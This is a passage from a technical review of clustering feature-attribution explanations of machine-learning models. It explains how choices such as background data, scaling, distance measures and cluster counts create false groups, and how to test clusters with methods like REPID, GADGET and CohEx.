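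The theorem also does not apply when the class of models is small. If an analyst knows that a model is linear, they can calculate the weight from the attribution and the distance from the mean, and then every response from the weight. Günther and colleagues prove a weaker result for decision trees. Given enough sample points, SHAP is informative for trees with a limited depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. One reason is that Shapley values for *d* features supply only *d* equations about $2^d-1$ unknown averages. With 20 features, there are 20 equations and more than a million unknowns. Another reason is that the Shapley values at an instance depend only on the overall average and on points that share at least one feature value with it. A deep tree can divide the input space so finely that these points put almost no constraint on its predictions elsewhere.

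Additivity alone doesn't make the attributions informative. The models in the impossibility proof are themselves additive, and Günther and colleagues find SHAP uninformative for additive models built from deep trees, even though the formula for the attributions is exact. One attribution fixes the height of $g_j$ at one point, relative to its average, but leaves the function almost unconstrained elsewhere.

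These results concern one explanation at a time, but an analyst who clusters attributions has thousands. In an additive model, plotting the attributions of feature *j* against its raw values traces the curve $g_j$, as Bordt and von Luxburg's test showed, and that curve shows the response to any shift in the feature within the range of the data. The instances at 2 and −2 sit on opposite arms of the parabola in this plot, but clustering only the attributions discards the raw values that distinguish them.

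## Choices in building the clusters that create false groups

To cluster a model's explanations, an analyst chooses an attribution method, background data, a treatment for correlated features, a scale for the attributions, a distance measure and a number of clusters. Most software has a default for each, so analysts can easily make these choices without noticing. Changing any of them can move instances from one cluster to another, even when the model stays the same.

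An analyst can check whether a choice matters by building the clusters twice with different settings and comparing the results using the adjusted Rand index. The index counts the pairs of instances that are together in both clusterings or apart in both, and corrects for agreement expected by chance. It equals 1 for identical clusterings and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. A low value suggests that the setting matters, but does not show which clustering is right.

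### The attribution method

Attribution methods often give different answers about the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found frequent disagreement among six methods across eight models and four datasets. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features. Methods can disagree without either being wrong. Shapley values merged Ana with Ben and integrated gradients separated them, and each was correct by its own definition.

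Plain gradients take the least compute, one pass through the network per instance, but they vanish where the function is flat. If a model levels off on its confident predictions, the gradients for those predictions are close to zero, and clustering will group them together even when they rest on different evidence. Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid this problem but are still subject to the impossibility theorem.

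The program TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for tree ensembles quickly and without sampling. For most other models, the exact calculation takes too long, so software estimates the values from a sample of feature combinations and background rows. Sampling is slow and adds noise. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to produce one explanation for each of 9,000 borrowers.

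The researchers repeated such calculations five times on the same trained models and the same people, drawing 100 new background rows each time. For a neural network trained on about 36,000 loan records, the top-ranked feature differed in 43 per cent of the pairs of runs. Yet the straight-line distances between runs almost never exceeded the researchers' threshold for a large difference. Since k-means uses straight-line distances, this suggests that cluster membership is fairly stable, but that labels such as "the cluster driven by credit history" are less reliable. However, the threshold came from randomly generated attributions, so an analyst still needs to compare the noise with the distances between their own instances.

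The noise also accumulates over features. If each of *d* attributions has an independent error with standard deviation σ, two instances with identical true attributions will typically appear $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. With 50 features and an error of 0.05 on each, the distance is 0.5. Noise of this size can split instances that belong together or fill the gap between two groups that really differ. If this happens, rerunning the attributions with a new random seed and clustering them again will give a low adjusted Rand index between the two clusterings.

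The choice of which output to explain can also create false groups. Bensmail (2026) points out in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* that when a network computes one score for each of two classes, adding the same quantity to both scores leaves every probability unchanged but can change the attributions for either score. Clustering the attributions for one score can therefore separate instances by a difference that has no effect on the prediction. Explaining the difference between the two scores, which is the log-odds, avoids this false split.

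### The background data

A larger background sample gives steadier attributions. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) measured this on intensive-care records. For systolic blood pressure, the variance of the Shapley values was 271 with 100 background rows, 44 with 500 and 24 with 1,000, so ten times as many rows cut the typical error to about a third.

A popular shortcut is to replace the background rows with a few averages from k-means. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much more closely. But on the loan data, it produced attributions that were three to eight times further from the full-background attributions than attributions from randomly drawn rows were. Someone who checks only whether reruns agree will miss this, because every rerun contains the same shift.

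In an additive model, changing the background doesn't change the straight-line distances used for clustering. It changes the average of $g_j$, which shifts every instance's attribution for feature *j* by the same constant. This holds only if every instance has the same background rows. If the software draws new rows for each instance, the sampling noise changes the distances.

Interactions remove this protection. With a baseline of (0, 0), the product model $x_1x_2$ gave the instances (4, 0.25), (0.5, 2) and (−1, −1) identical attributions. With a baseline of (1, 1), their attributions are (1.875, −1.875), (−0.75, 0.75) and (0, 0), so any clustering with enough groups will separate them. But the new baseline creates other false merges, because (4, 0.25) now has the same attributions as (−0.25, −4), where both slopes have the opposite sign.

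A baseline of zeros is convenient, while a sample of the population suits explaining why a person's prediction differs from the average. Sarpong and Commey report that changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zeros to averages can change the sign of most attributions, even for the same model and input. They consider this a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also identifies the choice of baseline as a cause of misinterpretation.

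#### Leakage from outside the cluster

When the background is drawn from the whole population, the model's behaviour far from a cluster can also affect the attributions inside it. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two regression models of a single feature that agree everywhere inside one group and differ outside it. Suppose both models return 5 for a member of the group, but their average outputs over the population are 3 and 7. By completeness, the feature's attribution is the output minus the average, which is +2 in the first model and −2 in the second. A reader would conclude that the feature raises this person's prediction in one model and lowers it in the other, although the two models are identical for everyone in the group.

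Their method, CohEx, tries to keep the outside behaviour out by repeating a cycle:

1. Pick some instances at random as centres, and assign every instance to the nearest centre by its raw features.
2. Recompute each instance's attributions using only the members of its own group as background data.
3. Average the new attributions in each group to get the group's explanation.
4. Add or remove centres so that the attributions within each group become more alike, still assigning instances by their raw features.
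5. Go back to step 2, and stop when several rounds bring no improvement.

The program runs the whole procedure from several random starts and keeps the best result. It penalizes making more groups than the analyst asked for.

Meng and colleagues measure leakage by building altered models. An altered model returns the same outputs as the original inside a group, but outside it each output has a probability *p* of being replaced by a random one. If $e_j$ is the average explanation of group *j* under the original model and $\tilde e_j$ is the same average under the altered one, the locality loss is

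$$L(p)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_j\lVert e_j-\tilde e_j\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

A loss of zero means nothing leaks in. There are also two measures of stability. One runs the method repeatedly and compares the groupings using the adjusted Rand index. The other adds a random instance to a group and measures how far the group's explanation moves.

The CohEx paper tests its method on an XGBoost model that predicts hourly bicycle hire, with SHAP as the attribution method. It compares CohEx with a version of Britton's VINE that clusters attributions, with REPID, which divides the data using a decision tree, and with a single pass of CohEx's own clustering without the recomputation.

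| Method | Spread of attributions within groups | Locality loss | Agreement between repeated groupings | Shift after adding an instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 0.80 | 3.08 |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 1.00 | 2.11 |
| Single pass | 0.48 | 3.19 | 0.39 | 2.60 |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

*Lower is better except for agreement, where 1 is best.*

CohEx greatly reduces leakage, as expected, because it removes outside instances from the background. Some leakage remains, probably because SHAP mixes the feature values of two members and the mixture can fall outside the group. The lower spread is harder to interpret, because recomputing the attributions changes the values used to calculate it. In Meng and colleagues' invented patient data, with SHAP instead of LIME, VINE and REPID had almost no spread and CohEx had slightly more.

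CohEx's weak point is that its group assignments are unstable. Two runs on the bicycle data agree only moderately, and when LIME replaced SHAP on the same data, agreement was close to zero for all four methods. Meng and colleagues list this instability as a limitation, along with computing time. CohEx's cycle also isn't guaranteed to converge, and it doesn't help with plain gradients because they use no background data.

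Unlike ordinary explanation clusters, each CohEx group has its own region of the raw data and its own background. Two distant groups that the model treats alike therefore stay apart, which is a false split, and instances with equal attributions in different groups can have different outputs. This makes CohEx better suited to describing what the model does in a region than to deciding whether two distant instances belong together.

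### Correlated features

When two features carry the same information, a model can use either, and the attributions can shift between them. Suppose a hospital records weight in both kilograms and pounds, and rescales each column to average zero among men and among women. The model returns the kilogram column for men and the pound column for women. A man and a woman each have a value of 1 in both columns, and the background for the attributions is half men and half women.

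Under the interventional version of Shapley values, which ignores the link between the columns, the man's attributions are 0.75 for kilograms, 0.25 for pounds and 0 for sex. The woman's are 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The two sets of attributions are 0.71 apart, so a clustering may well separate the patients, although both predictions depend on the same fact, the patient's weight. The observational version accounts for the fact that each column can be calculated from the other, so both patients get 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and fall into the same cluster.

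The observational version is not always preferable, because it requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another and would give the pound column half the credit even if the model never used it. Whether it is an error to separate the two patients also depends on how the clusters are used. If a clerk corrects only the kilogram column, the man's prediction changes and the woman's doesn't, so the two patients belong in different clusters for that change.

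An analyst who cares about the underlying evidence can add up the attributions of correlated features before clustering. In the example, both patients then get 1 for weight and 0 for sex, and completeness still holds. The sign of these false groups is a pair of clusters whose average attributions mirror each other on two correlated features and match on everything else.

Bensmail shows that such redundancy can produce several false groups, though in clusters of models rather than instances. In a test with two interchangeable copies of one signal, the explanations of 50 models fell into five clusters that differed only in the share of credit given to the first copy: 98, 74, 49, 32 and 5 per cent. This share varied continuously, and the algorithm divided the range into clusters. The test used a single synthetic dataset, so it does not show how common the problem is.

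### Signed, absolute and rescaled values

Suppose a credit model has two features, income and age, and the average log-odds are zero. Across all applicants, the standard deviation of the attributions is 2 for income and 0.1 for age. The table lists five applicants and their distances from applicant A under four common treatments. "Rescaled" means that each attribution is divided by the standard deviation of that feature's attributions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of attributions, so it compares their direction and ignores their size.

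| Applicant | Income, age | Predicted probability | Signed | Rescaled | Absolute | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0.2 | 90% | – | – | – | – |
| B | 2, −0.2 | 86% | **0.40** | 4.00 | **0** | 0.020 |
| C | 1, 0.2 | 77% | 1.00 | **0.50** | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| D | −2, −0.2 | 10% | 4.02 | 4.47 | **0** | 2 |
| E | 0.2, 0.02 | 55% | 1.81 | 2.01 | 1.81 | **0** |

Applicant A's nearest neighbour, in bold, differs under each treatment. With the signed values, it is B, whose prediction is closest to A's. With rescaling, it is C, because rescaling gives the small difference in age more weight than the large difference in income.

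Rescaling makes sense if features with small contributions still matter, as they might in a search for rare faults. But Lundberg and colleagues first clustered attributions because they are all in the units of the model's output, and rescaling gives up that advantage. It also magnifies any feature the model barely uses, including the sampling noise in its attributions, which makes false splits more likely. The clusters from a false split differ clearly on the rescaled feature but have almost the same average output.

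Absolute values work well for summarising which features matter, regardless of direction, but they put A in the same position as D, even though the model gives one a 90 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent. Grouping them together is a false merge under even the weakest sense of "treated alike", and the spread of outputs inside the cluster will show it.

Cosine distance is useful when the analyst wants to compare the mix of features and not the strength of the prediction, which is why Bensmail uses it. When it creates false groups, it wrongly groups strong predictions with weak ones, as with A and E. It is also more sensitive to the background data than straight-line distance. Adding a constant to every instance's attributions changes the angles between them but not the straight-line distances, so a new background can rearrange cosine clusters even in an additive model.

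### Distance and dimension reduction

With many features, small differences can outweigh a large one. If two images differ by 0.02 in the attributions of 500 pixels, the straight-line distance between them is 0.45. A pair that differs only by 0.4 on one decisive feature is closer. Summing the absolute differences instead makes the earlier bound on outputs apply directly, but gives scattered small differences even more weight. Heatmaps are also hard to compare when the images are misaligned. Meng and colleagues used straight-line distance on handwritten digits because these are cropped and centred, and warn that it may fail on more complicated pictures.

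Analysts often reduce the attributions to two dimensions with UMAP, which links each instance to a set number of nearest neighbours and then places linked instances close together. *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* (2025) reduced nineteen Shapley values per instance this way to study the remaining life of aircraft components. The result is easy to view, and with hundreds of features, a density-based algorithm may find few clusters without this reduction.

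UMAP measures closeness on a separate scale for each instance. An instance's nearest neighbour gets a full-strength link whether it is very near or fairly far, so dense and sparse regions come out looking similar. HDBSCAN looks for differences in density, so an analyst who runs it on UMAP coordinates will get clusters based on densities that UMAP partly created. When the number of neighbours is small, UMAP can also create false splits by breaking a continuous band of instances at chance gaps and plotting the pieces as separate groups. False merges occur too, because two dimensions can't keep apart everything that was apart in nineteen.

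*Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023) may mistake a continuous band of points for separate groups. It presents a UMAP plot of Shapley values as evidence that different states of machine health are separable. Precise rules can describe the clusters using only the number of cycles the machine has run. That number increases steadily, so the analysis may have divided gradual wear into stages. Those stages would still be useful for planning maintenance, but they wouldn't show that the model makes its predictions differently at each stage.

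This kind of analysis can recover real groups. Lin and Fukuyama simulated data in which one class had two subgroups, one with a positive first feature and a negative second feature, and the other with the signs reversed. UMAP showed no meaningful clusters in the raw data, but HDBSCAN recovered both subgroups from the Shapley values. In a later comparison, they used the clusters from one classifier to colour the Shapley plots of three classifiers, and the same subgroups appeared in each. Because the simulation had clearly separate subgroups built in, it can't show how often the method finds subgroups that don't exist.

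It is safer to cluster the full attributions and use UMAP only to display the result. Anyone who clusters the UMAP coordinates should repeat the reduction with several random seeds and numbers of neighbours. A group that disappears when the number of neighbours rises from 15 to 50 is a poor basis for a claim about the model.

### The number of clusters

Most algorithms need to be told how many clusters to make, and analysts often pick the number with the highest silhouette score. For one instance, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

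$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for the whole clustering is the average over instances. A score needs at least two clusters, so a search for the highest score can never return one.

The silhouette score can also be high when there are no groups. If the attributions are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half gives an average silhouette of 0.63. Cutting it into three equal parts gives 0.59, and into four, 0.57. An analyst would see a good score that peaks at two clusters, and might report that the model makes decisions in two ways. Attributions come close to this even spread when one continuous feature dominates the model.

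Spectral clustering has a different rule for choosing the number of clusters, the eigengap, which looks for the largest jump in a series of numbers called eigenvalues. The algorithm computes these from the matrix that describes the links in its network of instances. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of separate pieces in the network, and values just above zero indicate weakly connected pieces. If the series begins 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.41, the jump after the third value suggests three clusters. However, some jump is always the largest, even in a network that is one long, even chain. The first eigenvalues of such a chain grow in the proportions 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, so the jumps keep growing and the rule gives the largest number of clusters being considered.

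HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters itself, but the analyst has to set a minimum cluster size. Raising this minimum merges small groups or discards them as noise, which hides the small group of faulty predictions that a search for bugs is meant to find. Lowering the minimum breaks large groups into fragments.

#### A check with shuffled labels

Bensmail tested whether a clustering procedure finds groups where none exist. Bensmail trained logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, varying how strongly the training penalised large weights. The procedure then clustered the models' explanations, each of which was one model's average attributions over 200 patients. Each point was therefore a whole model, rather than a single instance as in an explanation cluster.

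The procedure ran k-means with two to eight clusters, chose the number with the highest silhouette score, and reported a single group if no score reached 0.15. To check this procedure, Bensmail shuffled the labels so that the models could learn nothing useful about tumours. Their accuracy fell to 90.6 per cent, below the 93.1 per cent from always guessing the more common class. The procedure still found an average of 2.00 groups over 20 splits of the data. Bensmail concludes that a count above one is not evidence of anything by itself. The real explanations did differ from the controls in how similar they were to one another. Every pair of real explanations had a cosine above 0.5, compared with 51 and 67 per cent of pairs in two sets of shuffled-label controls.

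In the main experiment, SHAP and LIME assigned 72.1 per cent of the models to matching groups, but about 56 per cent would match by chance. The chance figure assumes two unrelated groupings that each split the models about 32 to 68 per cent, as LIME's two groups did. The comparison is rough because SHAP usually produced three groups.

The two methods also gave different results for the number of groups. With LIME, the silhouette was highest at two clusters in all 100 splits, averaging 0.25. With SHAP, it was almost flat, at 0.67 for three clusters, 0.66 for four and 0.65 for five. Bensmail reads a flat profile as a sign that k-means is dividing a continuum, and a clear peak as a sign of real groups. The evenly spread line shows that a peak at two is not enough to establish real groups, since two is the smallest number anyone can test. Bensmail's description of the models supports this, because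 their explanations changed gradually as the penalty changed, with no gap between the two ends.

An analyst can also check clusters of instances by shuffling the labels, retraining the model, computing the attributions with the same settings and clustering them with the same rule. If the shuffled labels give just as many clusters and they are just as tight, the original clusters may reflect the form of the data more than anything the model learned. For example, a yes-or-no feature in an additive model has only two possible attributions, so it can produce two neat clusters in any such model that gives it enough weight.

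### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. A study that clusters attributions needs to state the following in enough detail for someone else to rebuild the groups.

| Choice | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Output | The class, and whether the attributions are for a raw score, the log-odds or the probability |
| Attribution method | The software and version, the number of samples, the random seeds, and how well clusters from repeated runs agree |
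| Background data | Which rows, how many, how the analyst selected or summarised them, and whether every instance had the same ones |
| Correlated features | The interventional or observational version, and any attributions added together |
| Scale and distance | Signed or absolute values, any rescaling, and the distance measure |
| Dimension reduction | The program, its settings and seeds, and whether the clustering used the reduced coordinates or the full attributions |
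| Clustering | The algorithm, the minimum cluster size, and the share of instances left unassigned |
| Number of clusters | The range searched, the scores for the whole range, and the result with shuffled labels |

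## Testing a cluster before relying on it

A tight cluster of attributions can hold instances that the model treats differently, so the analyst has to go back to the model and run it again. The tests below begin with the weakest senses of "treated alike" and work upwards:

1. Compare each member's output and attributions with the cluster's averages.
2. Change one feature in each member, rerun the model over a range of values, and plot every member's curve.
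3. Remove the feature on which the cluster seems to rest, in members and in non-members, and insert it into instances that lack it.
4. Repeat the tests on held-out data, with new random seeds and a second attribution method.

The first test checks whether the instances in a cluster have the same output and attributions, and the next two check whether the model responds to them in the same way. None of these tests can establish that the model uses the same mechanism for every instance. That requires interventions inside the model, such as testing whether a circuit found on one set of prompts also works on another.

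A cluster of ten instances is enough to try the tests on. The model returns $x_1x_2$, and both features average zero in the background data. Five instances are at (1, 1) and five are at (−1, −1). The model outputs 1 for all ten, and each has attributions of (0.5, 0.5) because Shapley values split the product evenly between the two features.

### Outputs and attributions

The first test requires no new model runs. In the example, both spreads are zero, so the cluster passes. A pass is only weak evidence that the model treats the instances alike, but a failure at this stage is serious.

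Averages can hide a few members that the model treats differently. If 98 members have a predicted probability of 90 per cent and two have 10 per cent, the standard deviation is only 11 percentage points. It is better to list the members furthest from the average and look at each one. To judge whether a member's distance from the average is large, the analyst can compare it with the spread across the whole dataset and with the difference between two runs of the attribution software on the same instance.

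Instances in a cluster sometimes have different outputs even though their attributions look similar. Either many small differences in attribution have added up, the attributions are not complete, or the software used different background rows for different instances.

### One curve per member

To test how the model responds to a feature, the analyst plots each member's individual conditional expectation curve by running the model on a grid of values across the feature's range. The curve for $x_1$ is a straight line that rises by 1 per unit for the five members at (1, 1) and falls by 1 per unit for the five at (−1, −1).

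| Members | Output now | Output after raising $x_1$ by 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Five at (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of all ten | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average change is 0, although no member has a change of 0. The average curve is flat, and an analyst who plotted only that curve would conclude that the model ignores $x_1$ in this cluster.

A single number can measure how far the curves diverge. First subtract from each curve its own average, so that curves of the same shape coincide even if one is higher. Then, for a group *G*, add up the squared distances between the members' curves and the group's average curve:

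$$R(G)=\sum_k\sum_{i\in G}\bigl(c_i(v_k)-\bar c_G(v_k)\bigr)^2$$

Here $v_k$ is a value on the grid, $c_i$ is member *i*'s centred curve, and $\bar c_G$ is the average of the centred curves. On a grid of −1, 0 and 1, *R* for the ten members is 10 + 0 + 10 = 20. If the analyst splits them by the sign of $x_2$, the curves within each half are identical, and *R* drops to 0 in both. The sign of $x_1$ would split the ten members the same way, but it can't explain the difference between the curves, because the test overwrites $x_1$.

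Centring removes differences in the curves' height, which matter when the output is used to make a yes-or-no decision. Two applicants with parallel curves can need very different raises to reach the pass mark, so a lender should also look at the original curves.

The features to vary depend on the claim. If the cluster is labeled as one where income drives the predictions, income is the first feature to vary. If the plan is to give the members advice, the features to vary are those they would change by following it, even when the attributions of those features are close to zero.

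### Removing and inserting the feature

Most cluster labels name a feature that the predictions supposedly depend on. A deletion test checks whether the feature is necessary for the members' predictions by replacing it with a background value and measuring how far the output falls. An insertion test copies the feature from a member into an instance that lacks it and measures whether the output moves towards the cluster's, which shows whether the feature is enough without the rest of the member's data.

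The test includes instances outside the cluster for comparison. Suppose a lender finds a cluster of refused applicants whose low scores seem to be due to a recent missed payment. Deleting the missed payment should raise their scores. If it raises the scores of applicants outside the cluster who also missed a payment by as much, the feature affects the model's scores in general and doesn't distinguish this cluster.

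The test result can depend on the replacement value. In the product example, setting $x_1$ to 0 changes all ten outputs from 1 to 0, because the product is then 0 whatever the other feature is. The cluster passes perfectly, even though half its members respond to $x_1$ in the opposite direction to the other half. Setting $x_1$ to 1 leaves the first five outputs at 1 and changes the other five to −1. Averaging the outputs over random replacements would hide the difference between the halves, because both would average 0. The analyst should therefore use several replacement values, the same ones for every member, and compare the members one value at a time.

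Insertion also exposes the problem. If the analyst copies $x_1=1$ into two outside instances at (0, 2) and (0, −2), the first output changes from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to −2, so having $x_1=1$ is not enough to produce the cluster's output.

Blanking out any part of a picture can lower a classifier's score simply because its training data contained no blanked pictures. To test whether a copyright tag makes the model classify a picture as a horse, the analyst should therefore also blank a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture for comparison. When two features carry the same information, such as weight in kilograms and weight in pounds, deleting only one may change little because the model can still use the other, so the analyst should delete both together.

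### Repeating the tests

The analyst has picked the clusters, and perhaps split one, after looking at the data, so the groups may fit accidents of the sample. To check this, the analyst computes attributions for held-out instances with the same settings and background rows, assigns each instance to the nearest cluster, and runs the tests on them. Rerunning the attribution and clustering software with new seeds shows whether the groups depend on sampling noise. Retraining the model with a new seed is a different test because it produces a different model. If the clusters change, each set may still describe its own model correctly.

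Testing a cluster with a second attribution method gives a result that is harder to interpret. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German credit data and treats agreement as evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the pattern is correct. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement with each other is less surprising than their agreement with LIME.

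Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) explain in *GRANITE* why such disagreements arise among methods that hide features and observe how the output changes. If two methods hide features in the same way, they can differ only in how they credit interactions. If they hide features differently, as the interventional and observational versions of Shapley values do, correlations between features also make them disagree.

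In the product example, one method might credit $x_1$ with the change in output when it is revealed first, which is 0, and another with the change when it is revealed last, which is 1. The Shapley value is 0.5, halfway between. Each method gives the same number to all ten members, so a second method would confirm the false merge. But the gap between 0 and 1 is a clear sign of an interaction and a reason to plot the curves for $x_1$.

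*GRANITE* also uses this to form groups, by splitting the data until two chosen methods agree within each part. In its main example, the model contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is either 1 or −1. Across all the data, the first-revealed effect of $x_1$ is 0 and the last-revealed effect is $3x_1x_2$. Among instances with $x_2=1$, both are $3x_1$. The methods can still agree on a single instance by chance, because several interactions may cancel out there, so agreement across the whole cluster is stronger evidence.

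### How many members to test

With a fast model, the analyst can compute curves for every member. For 2,000 members and a grid of 20 values, this takes 40,000 runs per feature. Other tests are too slow to run on every member, especially when somebody has to edit pictures or rewrite texts by hand, so the analyst has to use a random sample.

If the model treats a share *p* of a large cluster differently, the chance that a sample of *n* members misses all of them is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the sample must satisfy

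$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

When *p* is 10 per cent, testing 28 members leaves a 5.2 per cent chance of missing every member the model treats differently. Testing 29 lowers that chance to 4.7 per cent, so 29 is the smallest number that brings it below 5 per cent.

| Share treated differently | Members to test |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
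| 1% | 299 |

Small clusters need somewhat fewer tests. In a cluster of 50 with five exceptions, testing 22 members is enough. The analyst would have to test about 280 predictions to find at least one of 20 faulty ones among 2,000 sound ones.

The analyst has to draw the members at random from the whole cluster. Analysts often illustrate a cluster with the members closest to its centre, which are probably the least likely to be exceptions. If all 29 pass, exceptions could still make up nearly a tenth of the cluster. One failure is a reason to test more members, because a single case is little evidence of how many other exceptions there are. Sampling an exception helps only if the test can detect it. Setting $x_1$ to zero would find no exceptions in the product cluster, however many members the analyst tested.

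### Methods that group by response

An analyst who cares about the curves can group instances by them directly and skip the attributions. Britton's VINE does this for one feature at a time. It clusters the slopes of the curves, because clustering the raw curves produced groups that a person would clearly reject. It then fits a decision tree with a single split to each cluster, which gives a short description such as "temperature above 20". Clusters are merged if their descriptions use the same feature and direction and their thresholds differ by no more than 5 per cent of the feature's range.

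Britton tested VINE on three datasets. In 61 to 66 per cent of cases, the feature in a cluster's description was among the three that interacted most strongly with the feature under study, compared with 23 to 30 per cent for features picked at random. Britton also tried to reconstruct the model's predictions from the plotted curves alone. VINE's group curves did better than a single average curve on all three datasets and, surprisingly, better than each instance's own curve on two of them. Britton suspects that averaging smooths out erratic individual curves.

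VINE compares every pair of curves, so doubling the data quadruples the work, and datasets above 50,000 rows take at least several minutes. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, tested VINE on simulated data in which the slope for $x_2$ takes four values, depending on $x_1$ and $x_3$. VINE separated the curves sensibly with two clusters, but when it started with five and merged them into three, some groups still mixed curves of different shapes. VINE's one-split descriptions can also overlap or leave gaps, so an instance may match two of them or none. Meng and colleagues likewise require groups to occupy separate regions of the data, because otherwise it is hard to say what a group represents.

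#### Trees that split where the curves diverge

REPID avoids the separate description step. It takes the curves for one feature and tries every threshold on every other feature. For each candidate split it computes

$$R(G_{\text{left}})+R(G_{\text{right}})$$

with *R* as defined above, and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats the search inside each half. Herbinger and colleagues prove that *R* depends only on interactions between the varied feature and the others. In an additive model it is zero from the start, so there is nothing to split, and REPID avoids the false splits that clustering attributions produced under the lender's additive rule.

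In the four-slope simulation, the first split removed 83.5 per cent of the variation between curves and the next two removed another 14 per cent.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes GADGET, a method that searches for one set of groups that works for several features at once. It does this by adding up *R* over all the features of interest before choosing a split. GADGET can also replace the curves with Shapley values, or with accumulated local effects, which move each instance's value only between the edges of the narrow interval that already contains it.

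The paper's first illustration is close to the product example. The output rises with $x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and falls with it otherwise, so the average curve for $x_1$ is almost flat. GADGET made one split, near $x_3=0$, which removed about 98 per cent of the variation. Results on real data were good but less clean:

| Data | Model | Method | Features used for splitting | Variation removed |
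|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle hire | Random forest | GADGET | Working day | 88% |
| Risk scores of criminal defendants | Support vector machine | GADGET | Age, number of prior crimes | 86% |
| Spam e-mail | Random forest | GADGET | Text characteristics | 67% |
| Survival on the Titanic | Random forest | REPID | Mainly sex, class and fare | 64% |

Between 12 and 36 per cent of the variation in responses remained within the groups. The true share is probably higher, because the programs chose the splits and measured the improvement on the same instances.

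The groups are still informative. In the Titanic data, the predicted chance of survival falls on average until about age 20 and then levels off. It falls steeply for men in the middle and lower classes, but stays high at every age for women in the upper and middle classes, or with expensive tickets. In the defendant data, predicted risk falls quickly with age for people with few prior crimes and slowly for those with more than four. The model's predictions also differed more by ethnicity and gender in two of the four groups than in the others, which an average over all defendants would have hidden.

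The bicycle data are the most reassuring case. VINE on boosted trees and GADGET on a random forest both found that the hour of day affects predictions differently on working days, when commuters produce two peaks. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) used *Effector*, a software package for this kind of analysis, and found the same division in a neural network. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3 per cent of the variance in that network's predictions, and adding the group curves raised this to 90.2 per cent. But the interaction between hour and working day is strong and abrupt, so agreement on it doesn't show that these methods would find a subtle one.

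Computing time is rarely an obstacle with tabular data. Gkolemis and colleagues fitted the curves for 10,000 instances and five features in under 0.3 seconds, and the search for groups added one or two milliseconds because it reuses stored results. Using Shapley values was 10 to 100 times slower. When the team last checked, in July 2026, most other packages offered only average curves.

With dozens of features, a search can pick up interactions that aren't there. Herbinger and colleagues therefore screen the features before running GADGET. They shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and recompute *R* 100 or 200 times, and keep a feature only if its real *R* is above 95 per cent of the shuffled values. Together with a preliminary filter, this cut the spam data from 57 features to 12. The screening can be too strict. It rejected temperature in the bicycle data, yet allowing splits on temperature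 removed a further 15 per cent of the variation in the curves for hour of day.

### What response groups can miss

Each of these curves shows the effect of changing one feature at a time. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have a job, a bank account and a guarantor. Cara has only a guarantor, and Dan has none of the three. Any single change leaves both of them refused, so their curves are all flat and identical. If both get a job and a bank account, only Cara is approved. Testing combinations of features directly would reveal this difference, but even two features with 20 values each require 400 runs per member.

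Unrealistic inputs cause trouble when features are correlated. Britton found that the bicycle model predicted unusually low hire for spring days between July and December. No such days exist. The curve for the month had created them by changing the month of spring days without changing the season. Trees can split on such artefacts. When Herbinger and colleagues trained neural networks on two features with a correlation of 0.9, the version of GADGET that uses full curves chose the wrong feature for its first split in 30 per cent of runs, while the version that uses accumulated local effects never did. An analyst who prefers full curves can cut each one off where no similar real instances exist.

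GADGET also has trouble with interactions between many features, mainly in the version that uses Shapley values. That version divides each interaction equally among its features, so each feature's share shrinks as more take part. In a simulation with interactions of up to four features, the Shapley version found the second level of splits in an XGBoost model in only 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 90 per cent for the other versions. Recomputing the Shapley values inside each new group fixed this but required considerable computation. It is also a mistake to run the Shapley version on the members of one attribution cluster. In the product cluster, every member has the same attribution for $x_1$, so the program has no variation to split.

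Smooth interactions have no natural number of groups. If the model is $x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope for $x_1$ takes every value in that range. Splitting at zero removes 75 per cent of the variation in slope, and splitting each half again brings the total to 94 per cent. REPID and GADGET stop when a split's improvement is less than a set fraction of the previous split's, and Herbinger and colleagues recommend a fraction between 0.1 and 0.25. In this example, each second-level split removes 0.125 times as much variation as the first, so a setting of 0.1 gives at least four groups and a setting of 0.2 gives two, for the same model and data.

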